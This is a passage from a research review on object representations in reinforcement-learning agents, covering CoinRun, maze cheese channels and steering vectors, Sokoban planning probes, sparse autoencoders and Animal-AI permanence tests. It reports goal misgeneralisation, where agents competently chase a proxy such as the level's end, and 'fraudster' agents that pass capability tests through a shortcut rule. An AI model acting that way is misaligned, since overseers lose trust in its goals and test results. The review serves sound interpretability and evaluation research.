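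The *diversity hypothesis* generalises from this. It holds that a network will tend to develop features people can interpret at some level, such as that of objects, if its training varies enough at that level, and only if it does. CoinRun randomises the positions of objects, and the interpretable features detect objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's early layers seem to contain memorised colour configurations that are enough to tell them apart. Its rules never change, and the features in later layers are hard to interpret.

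The "only if" half of the hypothesis would be in doubt if agents trained on a few fixed levels still had features that reliably detected one kind of object. Evidence against the "if" half would be agents that trained on very varied levels and played new ones well, but had no such features for the objects that mattered. Because the hypothesis says "tend to", a single exception wouldn't refute it. A fair test would also need to define "enough" diversity in advance, since otherwise any failure to find these features could be blamed on too little diversity.

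The existing evidence is suggestive, but the team itself calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges disagreed a lot (for one network trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%), and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. The team also made the game's graphics more varied, hoping this would help them generate images that strongly activate a given unit, but they still got featureless clouds of colour. They suggest that diversity may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it, which is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

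### Groups of situations

An agent might also organise its later layers around situations, without representing each object separately. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) investigates this in CoinRun and three other games that generate their own levels. A module added to the network maps its features for each frame to a point on a plane, keeping similar frames close together. The module then assigns the point to the nearest of several learned centres and passes that centre's number back to the policy.

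Frames in the same cluster often came from the same kind of episode, such as a stretch of play that a person might call a skill, even when the scenery differed. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated how interpretable they were. Average ratings were above 4 out of 5, except on two of the three questions about the game *FruitBot*.

This shows that an agent can have interpretable groupings that aren't objects. It's weaker evidence that ordinary agents form these groups without the module, because training with it also makes the clusters tighter. A two-dimensional plot of an ordinary PPO agent's features, made with t-SNE, showed no clear clusters.

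### When the coin moves

CoinRun's levels vary in layout, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that runs to the end of the level therefore gets the same reward as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The team calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent in a new environment still acts competently but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

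An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin by accident, got it in 55.50%. The standard agent could have done better only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, using an invisible coin as the baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than the baseline predicted, so the coin may have had a small effect.

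Agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere. These agents trained on the varied levels from the start, so we can't tell from these results whether the original agents had a coin detector that they weren't using.

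Langosco and colleagues also found that, across 950 images from different stages of a level, adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to the value, while being near the end of the level raised it a lot. In Hilton's network, the coin feature did contribute to the value. The two teams used different networks and slightly different versions of the game. Networks may also divide credit for the end of a level between the coin and the wall in different ways, since the two always appear together in training.

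The agent's value and actions didn't match even for the substitute goal. The value was highest just to the left of the end wall, which suggests the agent should stop there. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Both outputs come from the same convolutional layers, so one network can use the same features differently for each. A feature that explains the agent's value therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it to explain the agent's actions.

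### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and found an alternative to the explanation that the agent had learned to look for yellow things. They first noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew both objects in pure colours and used 5 × 5 mazes in which both shapes stayed visible. They also removed dead ends so that neither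 object could block the way to the other.

A network receives a colour image as three grids of brightness, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green. The table shows where each object is visible against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
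| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the reward doesn't favour one over the other. If it happens to rely on green, it can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem because that is the only one of the two objects it detects. This looks like a preference for yellow.

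The team tested this by training 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. With textured backgrounds, most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the team replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line. Someone who saw only the second test might conclude that these agents chose by shape.

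With black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green line, though many had no strong preference. Agents with a stronger preference for the green line over the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line.

The colour channel doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered to it as well. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel and still chooses the line is probably using its shape too. Its detector might be better described as "a line in the green channel", which matches neither "yellow thing" nor "line".

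Chance can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Anyone testing just a few agents would probably have missed it. A supervisor also can't assume that retraining an agent with the same procedure will produce the same detectors.

### A preference for shape

A preference for yellow would set maze agents apart from children, with their shape bias, but it isn't a general property of such agents.

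In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal, and others on two goals in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores for each object, fitted to an agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object it would prefer in 90% of the remaining pairs.

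Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went to other crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly went to other red things. Black was the colour that mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training. If the agent starts with no preferences and trains on one goal, the model predicts the value *v* of another object relative to the goal as

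$$\frac{v_{\text{other}}}{v_{\text{goal}}} = \frac{\phi_{\text{other}} \cdot M \phi_{\text{goal}}}{\phi_{\text{goal}} \cdot M \phi_{\text{goal}}}$$

Here φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. *M* is a table of similarities between features, fitted to the choices of 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross should value a green cross 0.67 times as much as its goal and a red diamond 0.29 times as much. For an agent trained on a red diamond, the figures are 0.42 for a red cross and 0.39 for a green diamond, so colour matters slightly more than shape.

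Earlier training also affected which features the agents relied on. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross relied much less on the cross shape than agents trained only on the red cross. They could already find the new goal by its color, so they had less need to learn its shape.

Image size might explain part of the conflict with Langosco's result. Brown and Young's agents saw an 8 × 8 maze in 128 × 128 pixels, so each square was about 16 pixels across. In Langosco's mazes, a square was fewer than three pixels across, which leaves little shape to see. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents saw squares about 13 pixels across and still often followed colour, so the choice of colours and shapes must matter too. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence, so they couldn't measure how much the random seed changes an agent's preferences.

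Even an agent that follows shape may not have a shape bias like a child's. Many of the nouns children learn name things that share a shape but differ in colour, but an agent that has only seen one yellow line has no evidence about which of the line's features define the category. A closer comparison would train an agent on many goals, each with a fixed shape and varying colours, then show it a new goal in one colour and test whether it generalises by shape.

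### Channels that follow the cheese

The most detailed evidence about a single detector comes from another of Langosco's maze agents. It had learned to find cheese that was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged.

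The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others, it went towards the corner. The team could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the fork in the route, and the number of steps between the cheese and the fork. The straight-line distance to the fork improved the predictions even after accounting for the number of steps, so cheese that was close on the screen seemed to attract the agent even if walls made the route long.

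A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers looked at the activations and found 11 channels that were positive around the cheese, wherever it was. To check what these channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

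The channels therefore affect behaviour partly by indicating where the cheese is. If they did nothing else, replacing their activations with others for the same cheese position should have changed nothing. But in a further test, this shifted the agent's action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 1.26% when the cheese position was random and about 0.6% when 11 other channels were replaced instead. The cheese channels probably carry other information too, although the team may have happened to pick channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions.

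### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues then gave the network a false cheese position by changing only one activation, in one channel, to +5.5. The layer has 32,768 activations. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze that matched the edited activation. This is what we would expect if the channel represents where the cheese is.

To measure their control, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square of the maze in turn and calculated

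$$P = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

The formula multiplies the probabilities π of the *t* correct actions on the shortest path to the target, then takes the *t*-th root, so that long and short paths are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. The scores reflect how likely the agent is to take each correct step, not how often it reaches the target. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, it would follow every step of a ten-step path only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct route.

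Control was weakest for squares far from the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits. The network must therefore also detect cheese in ways the team didn't find, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The researchers also recorded the whole layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and the agent often acted as if the cheese were hidden. Adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place, not the strength of a general desire for cheese.

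*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to Heist, a game in which the agent has to collect several things. In Heist, strongly negative activations mark the places of interest, whereas in the cheese channels positive activations mark the cheese. The Heist activations become much more positive as the agent collects the things, so it is unclear whether such a channel represents a kind of object or something still to be collected.

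Exactly what activates the cheese detector is similarly uncertain. Mini and colleagues varied the maze and the position of the cheese, but the cheese always looked the same. A channel that responds to any small yellow patch, or to a particular pattern in a single colour channel, would have passed all their tests. The experiments with lines and gems make both possibilities plausible. Researchers could distinguish them by putting other yellow objects and recoloured cheese in the maze, then checking which ones activate the channels and which ones the agent approaches.

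## Boxes, squares and shapes in agents trained on puzzle games

The puzzle game Sokoban has several identical boxes, so it can show whether an agent keeps track of individual things or only detects things of a given type. A maze with one piece of cheese can't show this, because a cheese detector and a record of that particular piece would behave the same way. Agents trained on Sokoban represent where boxes will go, but researchers have found little sign that they keep a record of each box.

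### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. "Model-free" means that nobody built a world model into the agent. Its network has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid like the board, so every square has 32 numbers in each layer. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times,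 and each run is called a *tick*. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the DRC agent carries its memory over to the next move.

The agent's input labeled each square with one of seven states, such as "wall", "empty target" or "box on a target", so the agent didn't have to find the boxes in an image. The input didn't show which box was which from one step to the next, because all boxes looked the same in it. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

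### Reading a plan from the squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent plans by attaching information about the future to each square. They looked for two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

The label for each concept is up, down, left, right or never. It depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers labelled the earlier steps only after the agent had finished the level.

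They then trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square in one layer. Some probes also used the eight surrounding squares, and baseline probes used the raw input for the same squares. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five labels.

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square, raw input | 0.23 | 0.25 |
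| One square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Nine squares, raw input | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Nine squares, best layer | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Reading nine squares helped the baseline much more than it helped the other probes, so the network seems to store most of its information about a square at that square.

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because the raw state of one square leaves out everything around it, while the network's activations at that square can draw on the whole board. A better comparison is the same network earlier in training. Bush and colleagues trained new probes on versions saved during the first 50 million steps, and the probes' scores rose with training, so the architecture alone can't explain them.

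The team also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. Probes that used a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. The plan seems to be stored more like a map, with directions marked on the squares.

### How the plan forms

When the researchers drew the predicted box pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, two routes first led to the same target, and then one switched to another target.

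To measure this growth, the team made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks.

The extra time also changed what the agent did. In one set of levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that spreads back from the far end a few squares at a time.

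### Changing the route

To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues edited it. They took the probe's direction *w* for a label *k* and added it to the activations *g* at a square (*x*, *y*):

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

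| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the map, although the levels were simple and the team made the 200 of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on their own DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They used about 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. Editing the box directions changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often resisted pushes that would have got a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

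Editing the agent's own directions worked in only 20.7% of cases, even by this generous measure. Success rates for the agent's route were high in the first experiment, but Bush and colleagues had built levels for it in which the agent had a long way to walk, and its own directions probably matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

### A small board worked by hand

The arrows describe what will happen to boxes, but each arrow belongs to a square. A person would more likely think "this box goes to that target", and would still think of it as the same box after moving it. The board below shows how the two kinds of representation differ. It has no inner walls, and P and Q label two identical boxes.

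| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | target | |
| Row 2 | player | box P (square A) | square B | target |
| Row 3 | | | box Q (square C) | |
| Row 4 | | | | |

The player pushes P right twice, onto the target in row 2. It then walks four steps to get below Q and pushes Q up twice, onto the target in row 1. Both boxes pass through square B. The table shows the correct box push direction for each square, and then what a separate record for each box would contain.

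| Moves made | Square A | Square B | Square C | Record of P | Record of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | right | up | at A, going right | at C, going up |
| 1 | never | right | up | at B, going right | at C, going up |
| 2 | never | up | up | on target | at C, going up |
| 7 | never | up | never | on target | at B, going up |
| 8 | never | never | never | on target | on target |

After the second move, the label at B changes from "right" to "up". It used to describe P's next push and now describes one of Q's pushes, though Q hasn't moved. In the columns for the boxes, each record stays with one box and only its contents change, as in the object files that psychologists attribute to infants and adults.

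The map also has no fixed limit on the number of boxes. Bush and colleagues' agent trained only on levels with four boxes, but it formed sensible routes in levels with five or six. Infants, by contrast, can keep track of only about three hidden objects.

### What would show a record of one box

If the player instead pushes Q right and then up, and then does the same with P, the final board looks the same as before, but P and Q have changed places. In a larger level with other boxes still to move, a map of future pushes could be identical after both histories, while a record that travels with a box would differ.

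To show that an agent tracks individual boxes, a probe would have to identify the same box at its current square, whatever route the box had taken, in levels the probe wasn't trained on. Swapping the agent's records of two boxes should then make it treat each box as the other. A difference in activations wouldn't be enough, because a network with memory may retain many traces of its past.

In ordinary Sokoban, any box can go on any target, so an agent has no reason to learn to keep track of which box is which. If researchers found no sign of such tracking, that wouldn't show that the agent was incapable of learning it. A fairer test would mark one box at the start, remove the mark, and reward the agent only when that box reached a certain target.

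The closest existing test is a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained to predict which box the agent would push next. It had an F1 score of 0.74, but editing the activations along the probe's direction had the intended effect in only 5.5% of cases, or 15.1% by the generous measure. Even a successful edit would have shown only that the agent represents which box comes next, and it could do that without remembering the box afterwards.

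### Channels for paths

None of these probes looked for a record of each box, so such a record might still exist. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 memory channels of a DRC agent and labelled most of them by hand.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
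| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | a mixture of planned directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The channels mostly represent paths. Some of the entity channels respond to boxes, but none of the labels refers to one particular box. The input already marks the boxes, so these channels may do little more than copy that information. A weighted sum of the board's current contents correlated with the entity channels at 0.71, and adding future moves raised this only to 0.77. For the box-movement channels, adding future moves raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.66.

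To test the labels, the researchers erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing this to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. Editing the box-movement channels directly could change the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probe.

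The network's weights also show how it builds the paths. Some filters start a path at each box and each target, and starting a path is a box's main role in this process. Other filters copy a strong activation to the next square in the channel's direction, so that "right" at square A leads to "right" at square B, and weaker filters extend paths around corners. Walls produce negative activations, which stop a path and can spread back along it to erase a dead end. Where two directions are both active at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

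Square B is a problem for this scheme because it needs "right" now and "up" later. The network handles this with separate long-term channels, which hold pushes more than about ten steps away. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later push first appears in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one once the first box has gone. The network therefore distinguishes the two plans by timing and direction, and doesn't need to record which box each belongs to.

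The agent could still keep records of individual boxes. It sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it chooses when to switch. Inspecting one channel at a time could also have missed a record spread over many channels.

The team found similar path channels in four more agents trained from different random seeds, so the result isn't specific to one training run. But all five agents had the same architecture, whose memory is already laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found their two concepts in an agent with no memory between steps, though that network was also convolutional. The preference for squares may therefore come from the architecture as much as from the reward.

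### Shapes and buckets in a game with hidden rules

The Sokoban researchers had to guess the concepts or label channels by eye. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns features from the agent's activations, and researchers can then compare those features with human concepts. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies one to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR).

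The board starts with nine objects of various shapes and colours, and the player must put each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. In this experiment, rule 1 sends circles, stars, squares and triangles to buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and rule 2 sends them to buckets 1, 3, 0 and 2. The agent isn't told which rule applies, but one move is enough to find out, because no shape goes to the same bucket under both rules.

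The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was first trained to imitate successful moves generated by a script, and then trained with RL. Its input lists each object's position, shape, colour and size, so this agent too received a scene already divided into objects. After training, it typically tried a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other rule if the game rejected the move.

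The autoencoder turns the agent's activations *h*, a list of 256 numbers, into a much longer list *z* in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. A network can spread one feature over many units and use each unit for several features, and the hope is that each entry of *z* will isolate one of them. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert \hat{\ell} - \ell \rVert^2$$

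Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of *h*. The second term penalises the sum of the entries of *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. The usual method does not include the third term, in which ℓ is the agent's scores for its possible actions and ℓ̂ is a prediction of those scores from *z*.

Tan and colleagues compared the features with eight concepts, one for each of the four shapes and four buckets that the agent could choose. A feature's *precision* for a concept is how often the concept applies when the feature is active. For each concept, they collected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8, then measured *recall*, the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one of those features was active.

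| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks, because a group of features can be much less precise than its members when their false alarms add up. Suppose three features are all active on the same 8 correct decisions, and each is also active on 2 wrong ones that the others are not. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but the group's precision is 8/14, or 0.57. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, a group with the scores in the table would be active in about half of all decisions, although its bucket would be the right one in only a quarter.

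The third training term also makes a match more likely, because it rewards the autoencoder for keeping information about the agent's action, which includes the chosen shape and bucket. The study didn't include an autoencoder trained without this term, so it's unclear how much of the match depends on it.

Some individual features were easy to interpret. One was active mostly when the agent opened a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2. Both features describe an action in a certain situation, rather than simply circles or squares. The Sokoban agent's arrows similarly describe what the agent will do with a thing.

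Tan and colleagues didn't score features for the objects the agent left on the board, or for colour, which a person would notice but neither rule uses. Their study also can't show whether the agent distinguishes one circle from another. To find out, researchers could put two circles on the board and check whether any feature follows one from move to move while the agent deals with other objects. They would also need to edit the features during play, which the study didn't include.

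## Hidden and rotated objects in tests of children, chicks and agents

The puzzle-game agents could see the whole board at every step, so they never had to keep track of anything out of sight. Each kind of object also always looked the same. Psychologists test infants and animals by hiding objects and by showing them from new angles, and researchers have now given agents similar tests. These tests measure behaviour rather than the network's internals, but they can show whether an agent still tracks an object when it is hidden or looks different.

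### Hidden fruit in a virtual arena

Animal-AI is a three-dimensional virtual arena for giving agents tests from animal psychology. The agent sees the arena through a first-person camera. It moves among walls, ramps and boxes and earns points by touching green and yellow balls, which the designers call fruit. It loses points over time, and stepping on a red area of floor ends the attempt. In a 2019 competition, developers could train their agents in the arena with all its objects but didn't see the 300 test tasks in advance.

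*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10. Most of the agents used deep RL, some with hand-written additions. Each child and agent played 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels. On average, children earned 61% of the available points and agents 34%.

Level 8 tests object permanence. Fruit goes out of view, usually behind a wall, and the player has to find it. A randomly chosen agent outscores a randomly chosen child on this level only about 5% of the time. No agent's average score over the level's four tasks reached the pass mark, though some of the children's did.

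The agents' failure to reach hidden fruit doesn't show that they forgot about it, because an agent that can't get around a wall will fail even if it remembers where the fruit is. On level 3, which tests whether a player can get around fixed obstacles, a randomly chosen agent beat a randomly chosen child only about 3% of the time. The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, ran into a transparent wall and kept pushing towards the fruit behind it.

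Single successes are just as hard to interpret. Ironbar succeeded on one level 8 task, in which fruit rolled out of a red area and behind a wall, while the average child did poorly. But ironbar did worse than the average child on both tasks that required a choice between several hiding places. Both agents also beat the average child on two tasks in which the screen periodically went dark. This may not show memory for unseen things, because the agents received their own velocity as numbers at every step, while the children had to read it from a display as they played.

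The conditions also differed in ways that could favour either side. Children had twice as long for each task, because adults in a pilot study couldn't solve several tasks in the time the agents had. The children played at home, where an older sibling could have helped. Nobody outside the competing teams knew what the agents had trained on.

### Adding visible versions of the tasks

A better test pairs each hiding task with a *control task*, which has the same layout but leaves the fruit in view. A player who passes the control but fails the hiding task probably fails because the fruit is hidden. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) used three kinds of task with such controls in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

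- *Cups*: fruit drops into one of three walled areas, each with its own ramp. A player who climbs into the wrong area can't get out again. In the controls, the walls are transparent or missing.
- *Grid*: from a high ramp, the player sees fruit fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In the controls, the holes are too shallow to hide it.
- *Chick tasks*, modelled on experiments with real chicks: fruit rolls from the centre of the arena to one side while the player can't move. It ends up behind a wall or, in the controls, in the open. In some versions, the lights go out before the fruit has turned to either side. The player then has to work out where it went, for example because only one wall is tall enough to hide it.

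The team tested 30 children aged 4 to 7, five PPO agents and five DreamerV3 agents, which learn a world model. The agents of each type differed in what they had trained on. For comparison, the team also tested agents that moved at random and a hand-coded agent with no memory, which approached any fruit it could see, avoided red areas and walked around walls. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these players passed, with the control first and the hiding task second.

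| Player | Basic tasks | Cups: visible / hidden | Grid: visible / hidden | Chick: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 / 6.7 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 75.2 | 5.4 / 0 | 28.3 / 0 | 11.6 / 0 |
| DreamerV3, trained on basic tasks | 80.5 | 4.2 / 2.1 | 44.2 / 3.7 | 12.9 / 6.7 |
| DreamerV3, trained on basic tasks and all controls | 18.3 | 1.2 / 0 | 70.4 / 5.7 | 40.6 / 21.4 |
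| DreamerV3, trained on basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hiding tasks | 11.0 | 6.5 / 7.0 | 20.8 / 5.7 | 26.6 / 25.4 |
| Hand-coded agent without memory | 98.5 | 41.8 / 11.5 | 58.0 / 3.9 | 68.4 / 48.6 |
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 / 60.8 | 70.8 / 69.2 | 70.8 / 68.2 |

We can learn little from the cup tasks about object permanence in the trained agents, because none of them did better than random movement even when the fruit stayed in view. The grid tasks are more useful. The DreamerV3 agent in the third row, which had not trained on either version, passed 44.2% when it could see the fruit and 3.7% when it couldn't, about the same as random movement. The hand-coded agent's score fell similarly, while the children's hardly changed.

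This is decent evidence that the DreamerV3 agent didn't act on where the fruit had gone, but it isn't conclusive, because an agent that has never dealt with deep holes may avoid them for other reasons. The more dramatic fall in the next row, from 70.4% to 5.7%, is weaker evidence because that row's agent had trained on the controls but not on the hiding tasks.

The hand-coded agent passed almost half of the chick tasks with hidden fruit, although it has no memory. An agent that walks around whatever wall is in front of it will often come across the fruit. The hand-coded agent's score of 3.9% on the grid tasks rules out object permanence, which we might have credited it with if we had only its chick score.

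The trained agents were weak in general, so the study can't show what deep RL could achieve. They trained for only 2 to 10 million steps, far fewer than Hilton's CoinRun agent. Extra training on controls and hiding tasks often made them worse at the basic tasks, perhaps because it overwrote what they had learned. The paper also doesn't report whether the PPO networks had memory. An agent without memory can't use what it saw before the fruit vanished.

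### Agents that only look as if they have permanence

An agent could pass many of these tasks by following either of two simple rules. If it goes to where it last saw the fruit, it should do well on the cup and grid tasks but fail the chick tasks in which the fruit changes direction in the dark. If it looks behind the biggest wall, it should pass many chick tasks but fail with three equal cups or a row of holes. Voudouris and colleagues used both kinds of task because neither rule is enough to pass them all.

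Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, tried to automate this reasoning. Their method describes each task by its demands, such as how long the fruit stays hidden and whether there is a ramp, and estimates the abilities that best explain an agent's passes and failures. Leaving out a term for random noise, the model for a task with hidden fruit is

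$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(m - t)\;\sigma(p - nt)\;P_{\text{navigation}}\;P_{\text{vision}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *m* is the agent's memory ability, *p* is its permanence ability, *t* is the number of seconds the fruit is hidden and *n* is the number of possible hiding places. If *m* is 3, the memory factor is 0.73 for fruit hidden for two seconds and 0.27 for fruit hidden for four. The method multiplies the factors, so an agent needs every ability at once. If an agent fails whenever there is a ramp, whether or not the fruit is hidden, the method attributes the failures to ramps. If the agent fails only when the fruit is hidden, the method lowers its estimate of the agent's permanence or memory ability.

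To check the method, half the team wrote rules for 30 simulated agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks. The other half worked from the results alone and described the abilities of about 75% of the agents correctly. They were especially good at spotting agents that had object permanence but an unrelated weakness, such as trouble with red areas.

The method failed on the two agents that the first group had named "fraudsters". Both followed the rule of going to where they last saw the fruit. One passed every task on which the rule works, 99% of the total, and failed the rest. The method gave it the same object permanence score as an agent that passed everything.

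The mix of tasks explains the mistake. Fruit was hidden in 359 cup tasks and 191 grid tasks, but in only 36 chick tasks. The rule fails on only some of those chick tasks, so a fraudster could pass at least 550 of the 586 hiding tasks, or 94%. Its few failures were the only evidence that it lacked object permanence, and the method gave them no more weight than any other failures. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else.

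A probe could make the same mistake, much as a probe for the ball in Pong can read the opponent's paddle instead. A network might have a unit that stored where the fruit disappeared. In the cup and grid tasks, that location would always match the fruit's true position, so a researcher could reasonably label the unit "hidden fruit".

### Learning to find objects in boxes

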